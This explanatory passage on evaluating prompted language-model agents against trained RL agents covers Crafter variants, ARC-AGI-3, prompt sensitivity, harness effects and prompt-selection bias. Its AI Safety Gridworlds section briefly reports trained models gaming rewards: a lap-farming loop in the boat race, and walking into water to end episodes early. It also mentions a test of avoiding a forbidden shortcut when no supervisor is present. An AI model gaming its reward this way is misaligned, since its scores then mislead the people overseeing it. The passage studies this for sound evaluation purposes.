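Whether leakage matters depends on what the comparison is meant to measure. A model that has memorized Crafter is a good choice for a company that wants an agent to play Crafter, but the same knowledge invalidates a test of how well agents cope with unfamiliar environments.

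### Mars: when prior knowledge misleads

Tang and colleagues changed Crafter's rules so that knowledge of the ordinary game or the real world could hurt an agent's performance. In their version, called Mars, cows may attack, lava may be safe to walk on, and mining stone may produce diamonds. They changed the terrain, survival rules and task requirements, separately and in combination, and used a program to check that every achievement was still possible.

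Tang and colleagues trained PPO and DreamerV3 from scratch in each world for a million steps and then tested them in 20 games. The prompted agents all used GPT-4, with a text description of the screen, and had nine trials per world. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions. Skill Library stores plans that worked. Induction from Reflection, their own method, also writes down rules it infers from experience. Skill Library and Induction from Reflection had five episodes to learn from. Each table cell gives the reward, followed by the score.

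| World | PPO | DreamerV3 | ReAct | Skill Library | Induction from Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Crafter | 1.9 / 1.3% | 11.5 / 14.2% | 7.7 / 8.0% | 8.0 / 8.3% | 9.0 / 13.0% |
| Terrain | −0.1 / 0.3% | 9.3 / 13.0% | 7.4 / 7.6% | 9.5 / 11.9% | 8.0 / 11.8% |
| Survival | −0.6 / 0.2% | 8.6 / 10.8% | 6.4 / 8.0% | 7.9 / 9.7% | 7.7 / 11.0% |
| Tasks | 2.1 / 1.7% | 8.8 / 12.1% | 5.0 / 4.6% | 1.5 / 1.5% | 5.6 / 6.9% |
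| Terrain and survival | 0.0 / 0.4% | 7.1 / 7.9% | 6.7 / 7.1% | 3.0 / 2.8% | 6.8 / 6.7% |
| Terrain and tasks | −0.7 / 0.1% | 6.6 / 4.2% | 4.8 / 3.8% | 5.5 / 4.1% | 6.9 / 7.1% |
| Survival and tasks | −0.6 / 0.1% | 9.6 / 15.9% | 1.5 / 1.3% | 2.3 / 1.9% | 3.3 / 2.1% |
| All three | 0.1 / 0.6% | 5.1 / 4.0% | 0.7 / 1.0% | −0.5 / 0.2% | 0.1 / 0.6% |

A prompted agent's reward may drop because some of the new worlds are harder, so a drop alone doesn't show that its knowledge misled it. DreamerV3 provides a rough check because it had no prior knowledge to mislead it. When both survival and task rules changed, DreamerV3's reward was 1.9 lower than in the ordinary game, and Induction from Reflection's was 5.7 lower. If the extra difficulty lowered both agents' rewards equally, something else caused about 3.8 points of Induction from Reflection's drop, and misleading knowledge is the most obvious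 explanation.

Another experiment, in which Tang and colleagues gave ReAct the correct rules in its prompt, supports this. ReAct's reward rose from 1.5 to 4.9 in the world with new survival and task rules, but only from 7.7 to 7.9 in ordinary Crafter. Being told the rules helped much more when the model's own assumptions were wrong. Even with the rules, ReAct scored well below DreamerV3's 9.6 in the changed world.

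DreamerV3 had a million steps in each new world, while the prompted agents had at most five learning episodes, so the comparison doesn't show that trained agents adapt better to strange rules. Tang and colleagues say they included the trained agents only for reference, and that these agents don't solve the problem of adapting quickly.

An equal number of training steps doesn't guarantee equally good practice. After a million steps on ordinary Crafter, PPO scored 4.2 in Hafner's experiments and 1.9 in those of Tang and colleagues, who used the default settings of a standard software package. Their PPO did no better than random play.

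### ARC-AGI-3: practice during the test

In most of these studies, agents practise before the test. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, agents have to practise during the test, and each action counts towards the score. The games come without instructions, so an agent has to discover what its actions do and what the goal is.

The foundation tried the idea in a summer 2025 contest, with three public games for development and three private ones for the final test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists seven leading entries. The score measures how few actions an agent needed compared with people, averaged over levels and games.

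| Entry | Approach | Levels | Actions | Actions per level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Small network that learns during play | 18 | 255,964 | 14,220 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Rules and a small network | 13 | 109,108 | 8,393 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Search over a map of screens | 12 | 278,158 | 23,180 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Random actions guided by rules | 11 | 39,881 | 3,626 | 2.24% |
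| Fluxonian | Language model and a small programming language | 5 | 11,890 | 2,378 | 8.04% |
| Play Zero Agent | Random actions and a language model that watches video | 5 | 7,226 | 1,445 | 4.37% |
| Tomas Engine | Language model, crashed often | 1 | 79 | 79 | 3.70% |

StochasticGoose started each game knowing nothing and trained its network to predict which actions would change the screen. In one game it made nearly 350 useless clicks before it learned where clicking had any effect. It completed more than three times as many levels as the best language-model entries, but used 20 to 35 times as many actions.

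The ranking depends on the metric. The four entries without a language model rank highest by levels completed. By score, Fluxonian moves up to second place, and Tomas Engine, which completed one level, narrowly beats an entry that completed 12. The three language-model entries rank highest by actions per level, and StochasticGoose is second to last. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* describes the aim as completing the most levels, so Blind Squirrel won second prize although Fluxonian had the higher score.

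The number of actions per level is a rough measure. It includes actions spent on levels an agent never finished, and it favours agents that stopped after a few levels if the early levels are easier. The results may also depend as much on these particular games as on the agents. ARC Prize acknowledged that some of the games were too easy to solve by random search.

The full benchmark, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), penalizes wasted actions much more heavily. If a person needs *h* actions for a level and the agent needs *a*, the agent's score for that level is (*h* / *a*)², capped at 115%. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%. One that needs 14,000 where a person needs 20 gets about 0.0002%, so random search scores almost nothing even if it eventually succeeds.

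*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that only actions in the game count, not computation, so an agent can reason for any length of time before each action. This suits language models, which can generate thousands of tokens for a single move. The rule is sensible for measuring how efficiently an agent learns from experience, but it doesn't show which agent is cheaper to run.

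Entries from 2025 don't show what current agents can do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September 2026 with the foundation's standard harness, and EconoTimes (2026) reports 99.9% with a different harness.

### Telling a gridworld agent its goal

An agent can also lack information about what its designers want. The boat race that Çağatan and Zhao used comes from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments published in 2017. Language models may have been trained on text about these environments, so Çağatan and Zhao gave the models only the grid, the agent's symbol and the four possible moves. This reduces the risk that a model behaves well merely because it recognizes the test, but it also means the model has to guess the goal.

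Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96, and its visible reward from −19.94 to 6.82, when its prompt included an instruction to complete laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a related model trained to reason at length, reached a hidden reward of 48.42 without being told the goal.

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that missing instructions aren't the main cause of the failure, since a capable model can work out the task from the grid. Their results only partly support this, because stating the goal raised the score by 31 points, more than the 26 points that still separated the two models. The reasoning model may also have recognized the boat race, since the grid was unchanged.

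An agent can earn a high hidden reward for the wrong reason. In another gridworld, an agent should not avoid a tile that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did almost perfectly, but only because it mistook the letter "I" on the tile for an item to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao then used reinforcement learning on four smaller models, again leaving the goal out of the prompt. In the boat race, training raised the two larger models' visible rewards from about −24 and −35 to about 22, and their hidden rewards from about −23 and −29 to near 0. Both models learned the same back-and-forth loop as GPT-5-mini. In a second environment, where agents should avoid a forbidden shortcut even when no supervisor is present, the largest model's visible reward rose from −62.5 to about 40 and its hidden reward from −62.5 to about 25.

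Çağatan and Zhao emphasize the gap between the two rewards, but hidden reward also rose considerably from these models' starting levels. Saying that training "fails to improve" hidden performance is therefore too strong for these two cases. The longest runs of the largest model also stopped early because of cost.

Practice helped most in an environment where the layout of lava changes between training and testing. All four large prompted models scored below zero on average there, while the smaller trained models succeeded. In a fourth environment, most of the trained models learned to walk into water, apparently because this ended the episode before they received more penalties for wasted steps.

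These results can't show whether training makes an agent behave worse than prompting does. The prompted models were much larger than the trained ones, and only one prompted model was ever told its goal. A cleaner experiment would test one model in four conditions: trained and untrained, each with and without the goal in the prompt.

### Practice and observations in PARL

PARL, the study behind the Blackjack example, shows how a mismatch in practice or observations can be hard to spot. Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger tested GPT-4o on three simple games with a record of its practice episodes in the prompt, with no record, and with a record in which random numbers replaced the rewards. They compared it with agents trained using PPO, the deep Q-network (DQN) and A2C. GPT-4o and the trained agents had as many practice episodes in the other two games as in Blackjack. The table gives average rewards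 over 100 test games.

| Agent | Blackjack | Frozen Lake | Moves per game of Frozen Lake | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with practice | 0.20 | 0.66 | 6.4 | −697 |
| GPT-4o without practice | −0.07 | 0 | 3.3 | −569 |
| GPT-4o with random rewards | −0.12 | 0 | 3.9 | −808 |
| PPO | 0.04 | 0.67 | 34.7 | −100 |
| DQN | −0.04 | 0.61 | 36.8 | −100 |
| A2C | −0.02 | 0.62 | 35.0 | −100 |

In Blackjack, GPT-4o did about as well without practice as the networks did after 100,000 games, which fits the idea that it already knew the game. Its gain from practice, to an average of 0.20, is harder to believe, because no strategy could average that much in the long run. Even perfect play loses slightly on average in this version, since a player who goes over 21 loses before the dealer has to draw. Much of the gain must therefore come from lucky cards or an unnoticed difference in the setup. All the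 trained agents were close to the best possible result, so Blackjack is a poor game for telling good agents apart.

In Frozen Lake, the agent must cross a four-by-four grid without falling into a hole. GPT-4o had no useful knowledge of the map and never reached the goal without practice. After 100 episodes it did about as well as the trained networks, apparently with far less practice than they needed.

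The nearly equal rewards may come from two different games, though. The shortest route takes six moves, and GPT-4o needed an average of 6.4 per game, while the networks needed about 35. The lake is supposed to be slippery, and in the standard version a player goes in the intended direction only a third of the time. In the example log that Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger print, all 12 of GPT-4o's moves go where intended. The probability of that on the standard slippery lake is (1/3)¹², or about one in 530,000. GPT-4o probably played on ice that wasn't slippery, or was much less so, and the networks' long games suggest that their ice was slippery.

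The form of the observation mattered as well. The games describe their state in numbers. In Taxi, where the agent has to pick up a passenger and deliver them, one number encodes everything:

state = ((row × 5 + column) × 5 + passenger) × 4 + destination

State 201, for example, means that the taxi is in row 2, column 0, and the passenger is waiting at the red stop and wants to go to the green one. Menchaca Resendiz and Klinger tested GPT-4o with these raw numbers and with a script that translated them into sentences. In Frozen Lake, its average reward during practice reached 1 after 32 episodes with the script, but only 0.55 by the end without it. Each average covers only five episodes, so the averages vary a lot, but the advantage appeared in all three games. All the results in the table were obtained with the script.

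No agent ever delivered a passenger in Taxi. The trained networks learned to drive around for 100 steps, losing 1 point per step but avoiding the 10-point penalty for an illegal pickup or drop-off. Taxi is a standard beginner's exercise for reinforcement learning, so three failures after 100,000 episodes suggest poor training settings more than a lack of practice. GPT-4o's score of −697 corresponds to about 66 illegal pickups or drop-offs in 100 steps, compared with about 33 for actions chosen at random.

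Practice also made GPT-4o worse in Taxi, where it lost only 569 points without the record of earlier episodes. Yang, Leitner and Burke (2025), in *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making*, found a similar effect in simple grid mazes with much smaller models. With a basic prompt, Llama 3.1 8B reached the goal in 98% of games on an open 16-by-16 grid. Adding reports on its moves and rewards, along with instructions to reason step by step, reduced this to 79%. When the prompt also included the model's own summary of its strategy, it never reached the goal. A trained PPO agent succeeded every time. The effect varied by model. The even smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B still succeeded in 99% of games with the reports and 69% with the summary as well. Giving a prompted agent more experience to read can therefore put it at a disadvantage, even when the aim is to match the trained agent's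 practice.

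## Prompt wording and the software around the model

Manuals, practice records and stated goals change what a prompted agent knows. Its score can also change when the same information is worded differently, or when different software passes the same prompt to the model. A network trained from scratch has no prompt, so wording often affects only one side of a comparison.

### Measuring sensitivity to wording

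Prompt sensitivity is the spread of an agent's scores over a stated set of equivalent prompts, which ask for the same thing and contain the same information. Researchers have to state the set because ten versions that differ only in punctuation may give a much smaller spread than ten versions written by different people.

Suppose an agent scores 62%, 58%, 55%, 51% and 34% with five equivalent prompts.

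| Summary | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 52% | How well does the agent do with a typical prompt from the set? |
| Best | 62% | How well can it do once someone has found a good prompt? |
| Worst | 34% | How badly can it do for a user with an unlucky wording? |
| Range | 28 points | How far can wording alone move the score? |
| Standard deviation | 11 points | How far from the mean is a typical prompt? |

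A trained agent that scores 55% on the same tasks does worse than the best prompt but better than the average one. The best prompt's score needs checking on new tasks because it was picked for being high.

The range of scores grows with the number of prompts. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected range is about 3.1 standard deviations for ten prompts and 5.0 for a hundred. Standard deviations are therefore better than ranges for comparing studies that used different numbers of prompts.

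### Large early effects and a dispute about scoring

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the layout of prompts: separators, spaces, capital letters and the numbering of answers. They tried ten random layouts on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for the open model LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Layouts that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that it lost by at least 2 points with a different layout.

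Rewording instructions had similar effects. In *State of What Art*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write around 200 paraphrases of each instruction, and a person removed the faulty ones. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered accuracy by 28 points on average for the small model Flan-T5-large and raised it by 46 for the larger Flan-T5-XL. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B scored 74% with its best paraphrase and averaged 17% over all of them. Mizrahi and colleagues proposed a score that combines the two, best × (1 − (best − mean)), which gives Falcon-7B 0.74 × 0.43, or about 32%.

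The models in both studies are now old, and some of the sensitivity may have come from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. One benchmark was ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test unrelated to ARC-AGI. Such tests are often scored by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the listed options, without letting it write an answer. With this method, the scores of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. When the model wrote its answer and a second language model judged it, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The same change in scoring raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

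The problem was rigid scoring, which a carefully written program can avoid as well as a judge can. On a mathematics benchmark where the scoring program recognized equivalent expressions, the rankings were about equally stable whether the program or a judge scored the answers.

Stable averages can hide changes on individual questions, though. Hua and colleagues also had people grade answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, only 52% of the questions received the same grade under every template. Gains on some questions evidently canceled losses on others. With only 20 tasks, such changes are less likely to cancel out.

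In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) gave 61 types of prompt to ten models that can process images or video, and found accuracy differences of up to 15%. Rigid matching explains little of this, at least for the two models whose outputs they checked by hand, because their program extracted the models' answers correctly more than 99% of the time. The results are still compatible with those of Hua and colleagues, because many of the prompts were not equivalent. One told the model to act as a careless student, and another said there was a 25% chance that option A was correct. The study therefore measures sensitivity to instructions as well as to wording.

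*Promptception* gives a good reason not to rely on a single prompt. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o beat the tiny open model InternVL2.5-1B by only 3.5 points on one image benchmark. Averaging the scores across prompts, after dropping the highest and lowest tenth, widened its lead to 11.9 points.

Newer work hasn't settled how much prompt sensitivity remains. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured how combinations of words in a question affect the model's output. In 50 open models, small edits to the prompt template changed many of these effects even when the answer stayed the same. Larger models and those fine-tuned to follow instructions were less sensitive. A language model fine-tuned on the task itself might also be less sensitive, but they didn't test that.

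### Wording in tasks with many steps

These results come from single answers, but an agent's wording can also determine whether its actions work. A judge can accept a correct answer in unusual words, but a text game that expects "go to cabinet 1" may reject a synonym. The agent then wastes a move, whereas the same mismatch in a question-answering test would be a scoring error.

Small effects of wording can also add up over a long task. If a task needs 30 correct steps in a row and each succeeds independently 99% of the time, the agent finishes 74% of its attempts. If a worse wording lowers the rate to 97% per step, the agent finishes only 40%. Real agents can often recover from a mistake, so this is an extreme case. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) similarly notes that the effects of a misread instruction can spread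 through later actions. It is also unusual in testing paraphrases on both prompted and trained agents. It covers 29 types of paraphrase, five prompted models and agents fine-tuned with four reinforcement learning algorithms.

*Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) varied the prompt for ReAct, a method that alternates written reasoning with actions. In AlfWorld, a text game about household chores, the prompt contains two worked examples of the same type of chore as the test task. The table gives success rates in percent.

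| Prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| No written reasoning in the examples | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| Irrelevant reasoning in the examples | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Synonyms for objects and places in the examples | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| One example of a different chore | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
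| Both examples of a different chore | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

Substituting synonyms comes closest to changing only the wording. It nearly eliminated GPT-3.5-Turbo's successes and cut GPT-4's from 16 of 60 tasks to 6, while Claude Opus's fell only from 34 to 30. But the game kept its original vocabulary, so an agent that copied "aerosolbottle" from an example would name an object that doesn't exist in the game. Some of the drop may therefore come from misleading object names in the examples.

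The largest consistent effect came from replacing both examples, which changes the content of the prompt. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that ReAct's success depends mainly on how closely the examples resemble the task. They also tested WebShop, a simulated online store, but success rates there were below 9% with every prompt, so they could not fall much. GPT-4's rates of 4% and 8% differ by two tasks out of 50.

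These models are also old, but wording can still change what newer agents do. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), agents decided for themselves what to do in public-service scenarios. In 60% of runs of an education scenario with the original prompt, a Qwen model stated that it needed an instruction. The rate was 0% with one rewording and 100% with another. With ten runs per version, the difference between 0% and 100% is very unlikely to be due to chance. An agent without a set goal probably depends more on hints in the wording than one that has to fix a software bug. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of 19 coding agents, found that the harness's system prompt has less influence as models become more capable.

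### What a harness contributes

The prizewinners in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* built different harnesses. The winning entry, The Duck, had a small open model write and run Python code to play the games. It deleted the oldest messages as the game went on, so the text always fit within the model's input limit. The runner-up, Reki, gave its model pictures of the board and asked for the next one to four actions in JSON, a structured text format. Reki also repaired malformed replies, allowed only legal actions and updated a written memory about every ten steps.

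Adding parts to an agent can make it worse. The Duck's team reported that hand-built tools hurt its model. The third-place entry could generate several possible actions and choose among them, but its best run had this feature switched off.

Whether a part of the software around the model helps also depends on the game. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B a step for reflecting on past moves and another for planning ahead, and its median score in a simple gambling game fell from 40.35 to 34. In rock-paper-scissors, reflection combined with rules that the model revised after each game raised its median from 17.15 to 26, but the three runs ranged from 12 to 36.

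Researchers disagree about whether the harness matters more than the model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that it often does on long tasks when the models are about equally capable. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a shared harness. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 9.5 points higher in Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code. But much of the paper's evidence comes from published cases where changing the harness made a clear difference, so it doesn't show how large a typical effect is.

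*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found instead that the model mattered more than the harness. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the gap between the best and worst model was 0.451 on the score scale, about five times the gap of 0.087 between harnesses. *Beyond Resolution Rates* found that the same model in two harnesses had the same outcome on 85–93% of 500 coding tasks, while most pairs of different models agreed on only 60–80%. These results can all be true because six leading models differ much less from each other than a broad collection of strong and weak ones.

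Small tests can exaggerate harness effects. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness lowered GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks from 0.667 to 0.400, a difference of four tasks. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks, when the researchers repeated its test with nothing changed.

A shared harness removes some of the problem. In *MedicalHarness*, the score of model *m* in harness *h* is

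score = μ + α*ₘ* + β*ₕ* + γ*ₘₕ* + noise

Here μ is the overall average, α*ₘ* is the model's effect, β*ₕ* is the harness's effect, and γ*ₘₕ* measures how well that model and harness suit each other. Subtracting the scores of two models in one harness removes β*ₕ*, but the difference between their γ terms remains. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) relies on removing β*ₕ* this way when it compares models.

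That difference can change a ranking. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3 Pro leads Claude Opus 4.7 73.9% to 66.1% when both use the same harness, Terminus 2. When each uses its own company's tool, Claude leads 68.9% to 65.8%. Chance could explain the second gap, but it less easily explains the 10.9-point swing between the two comparisons.

A shared harness isn't neutral either when one side trained in it, as the command-line model of Yang and colleagues did.

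### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is an example of how much the harness, the software around the model, can matter. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the benchmark's semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness passes on only the notes that the model writes in its visible replies. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

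| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
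| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The best scores, 62.7% without the adapter and 99.9% with it, come from different effort levels. At the same level, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 at low effort. With the adapter, effort hardly changes the score, and the differences are too small to show that "high" is the best setting.

In the standard harness, the model did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning has to work out its plan in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, some of the plan may be in hidden reasoning, which the harness discards. ARC Prize doesn't test this explanation.

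The adapter also used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both harnesses solved. It would therefore still do better in a comparison that limited both harnesses to the same number of tokens.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model itself has to select what information to keep, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. A common harness also limits how much human knowledge of the games can enter through the software.

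Customers can use the features of the provider's harness, so a score without them underestimates what customers can get from the model. Using an identical interface also handicaps some models more than others, because a model that keeps its plans in hidden reasoning loses more than one that writes everything down. ARC Prize now reports both results with separate labels.

The choice of harness could decide a comparison with a trained agent. If a trained agent scored 80% on the same games, GPT-6 Astra would lose by 17 points in the standard harness and win by 20 with the adapter. Each system should have the best harness available to a buyer if the claim is about which one to buy, but they should use the same harness if the claim is about how well models manage with the same minimal help. Researchers with enough money can run both comparisons.

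If each side gets its best harness, researchers also have to choose the harnesses without looking at the final scores. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, therefore chose a harness for each model using one set of tasks and measured the benefit on another. It also kept tasks that shared a grading template in the same set, so that the selection couldn't exploit the template.

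A harness can also be too specialized. For *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the other public games, which those researchers hadn't seen. In a variant of TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. In another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without it. The foundation picked these two games to illustrate a pattern of extreme results, so they don't measure the harness's average benefit. The TR87 result does show that the model could read the board and send valid actions but lacked a suitable strategy. A harness that supplies such a strategy serves a similar purpose to training on related games, so researchers should count the work spent on it when they compare how much preparation went into prompted and trained agents.

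### Memory limits and broken tests

The computer running the test can change the score even when the model, prompt and harness stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six levels of computing resources. At the strictest level, the system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended memory, and at the most generous there was no limit. The success rate was 6 points higher without limits than at the strictest level, and the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%.

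Preventing crashes explains only part of the gain. When resources rose from the recommended level to three times that level, errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate didn't clearly change, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points while successes rose by almost 4 points. The additional memory let agents use methods that had been impossible before. On one statistics task, some models began by installing many software packages, which used up the memory under strict limits. Others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed much less memory.

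A memory limit can therefore favor one style of working over another. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher cutoff, far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise. It also advises being skeptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched.

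Time limits need similar care. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task eight hours, and leading models now rarely or never run out of time. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and replies that exceed the maximum length. These errors come from the model and its settings, so it would be wrong to rerun those tasks as if a server had crashed.

The tasks can also be broken. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking of 19 agents, which is reassuring for comparisons among similar agents. But an agent trained on tasks with the same defects might have learned to work around them, in which case the fixes would help the prompted agent more.

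### Building a prompt set and logging failures

Researchers can start by listing every fact the prompt must contain, such as the goal, the permitted actions and the meaning of each observation. Every version of the prompt has to include all of these facts and no extra rules or hints, which would change what the agent knows. Several people should write versions independently, and a language model can write more versions. Varying the wording, layout and order of the information separately helps researchers tell which of them affects the results.

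Someone who hasn't seen any scores should then check the prompt versions. Mizrahi and colleagues found that 84–90% of their automatic paraphrases were valid, and that removing the faulty ones hardly changed the rankings. But they had about 200 paraphrases per task, and in a set of eight, one faulty prompt makes up an eighth of the average score.

The number of prompts needed depends on which summary statistic is reported. If scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across prompts, the mean over *K* prompts has a standard error of 5/√*K* points from prompt choice alone, which is 2.9 for three prompts, 1.6 for ten and 1.0 for 25. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) used three versions of each of four prompting methods and averaged the scores, which is much better than using one version. Hua and colleagues found that 12 templates gave nearly the same results as more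 than 100 on ARC-Challenge. For agents, about ten prompts is a reasonable starting point, though there is less evidence for them.

Estimating the mean doesn't require running every prompt on every task. To save money on OpenAI's models, Mizrahi and colleagues drew a random paraphrase for each test item and repeated the procedure 20 times. Estimating the best score, the worst score or the range takes more runs, because each prompt needs its own accurate score. If ten prompts each had a true success rate of 50% and ran on separate random samples of 50 tasks, chance alone would produce an expected range of about 22 percentage points. Using the same tasks for every prompt reduces this noise but doesn't remove it if the agent's runs vary.

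The harness should save every raw reply together with the action it extracted, and record failures by type. AlfWorld provides some simple examples.

| Event | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable reply | A paragraph of reasoning without a command | Format error, and whether a retry fixed it |
| Impossible action | Putting down a bottle the agent isn't holding | Invalid action, and the state of the game |
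| Poor legal action | Opening the same empty cabinet ten times | Bad decision |
| Refusal or cut-off reply | The text reaches its maximum length before the command | Model or settings error |
| Outside failure | The game's server crashes | Infrastructure error |

An invalid action can come from poor planning or from not knowing the required command, so it needs its own category. In AlfWorld, Bhambri and colleagues found that the action after a written thought was invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5-Instruct and about 80% of the time for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

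A second test, with a harness that tolerates them, shows how much format errors lower a prompted agent's score. Suppose the agent solves 40 of 100 tasks when every unreadable reply loses a turn, and 55 when the harness repairs the format without changing the intended action. A trained network that solves 50 beats the agent in the strict harness, but the prompted model may still make better decisions, so the results should include both of the agent's scores.

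Dropping every run with a format error doesn't replace this test. Long, difficult tasks give an agent more chances to write an unreadable reply, so too many of the remaining runs would be on easy tasks.

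## Tuning effort and the choice of the best prompt

People who build a prompted agent usually run their first prompt, see what goes wrong and rewrite it. Researchers who train agents similarly tune hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that training doesn't adjust. Arumugam and Griffiths (2025) draw this parallel in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* and conclude that tuning the baselines' prompts is an important part of an evaluation.

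Arumugam and Griffiths built an agent that splits a classic exploration algorithm into three jobs for a language model. They compared it with three existing designs for language-model agents in games such as Wordle. They rewrote each prompt by hand until it did its job in preliminary experiments. The existing designs needed few rounds of rewriting, while some parts of the new agent needed more. They don't claim that any of the prompts is the best possible, and they doubt that any paper on language-model agents could honestly claim this.

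Unequal tuning effort can favor either side. In Crafter, GPT-4 earned a reward of 12.3 with its full chain of questions, far more than the 1.9 that PPO earned with default settings. But with its simplest prompt, GPT-4 earned only 2.4, less than the 4.2 earned by the better version of PPO. The two PPO figures come from different test procedures, but the differences that reverse the ranking are not small.

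### Choosing the winner on the test tasks

Suppose researchers test 20 equally good prompts on 30 tasks and report the best score, and the agent has a 50% chance of success on every task with each prompt. The standard deviation of one prompt's score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or 9.1 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt will score about 50 + 1.87 × 9.1, or 67%. In new runs it would average 50% again, because the extra 17 points were due to luck.

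The same calculation gives the average inflation, in percentage points, for other numbers of tasks and prompts.

| Tasks | Best of 5 prompts | Best of 10 | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10.6 | 14.0 | 17.0 | 22.9 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 9.3 | 12.5 |
| 500 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

These figures are close to the worst case for pass-or-fail tasks. If half of the 30 tasks had a 90% chance of success and half had 10%, the average would still be 50%, but scores would vary less by chance. The best of 20 prompts would then score about 10 points above its true success rate.

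Prompts usually differ in quality, so choosing among them also brings a real gain. Let τ be the standard deviation of the prompts' true success rates and σ the standard deviation from luck. On average, a fraction τ² / (τ² + σ²) of the best-scoring prompt's lead over the average prompt is real. With τ = 5 points and σ = 9.1, the best of 20 prompts scores about 19 points above the average prompt, but only 23% of that lead, or 4.5 points, is real.

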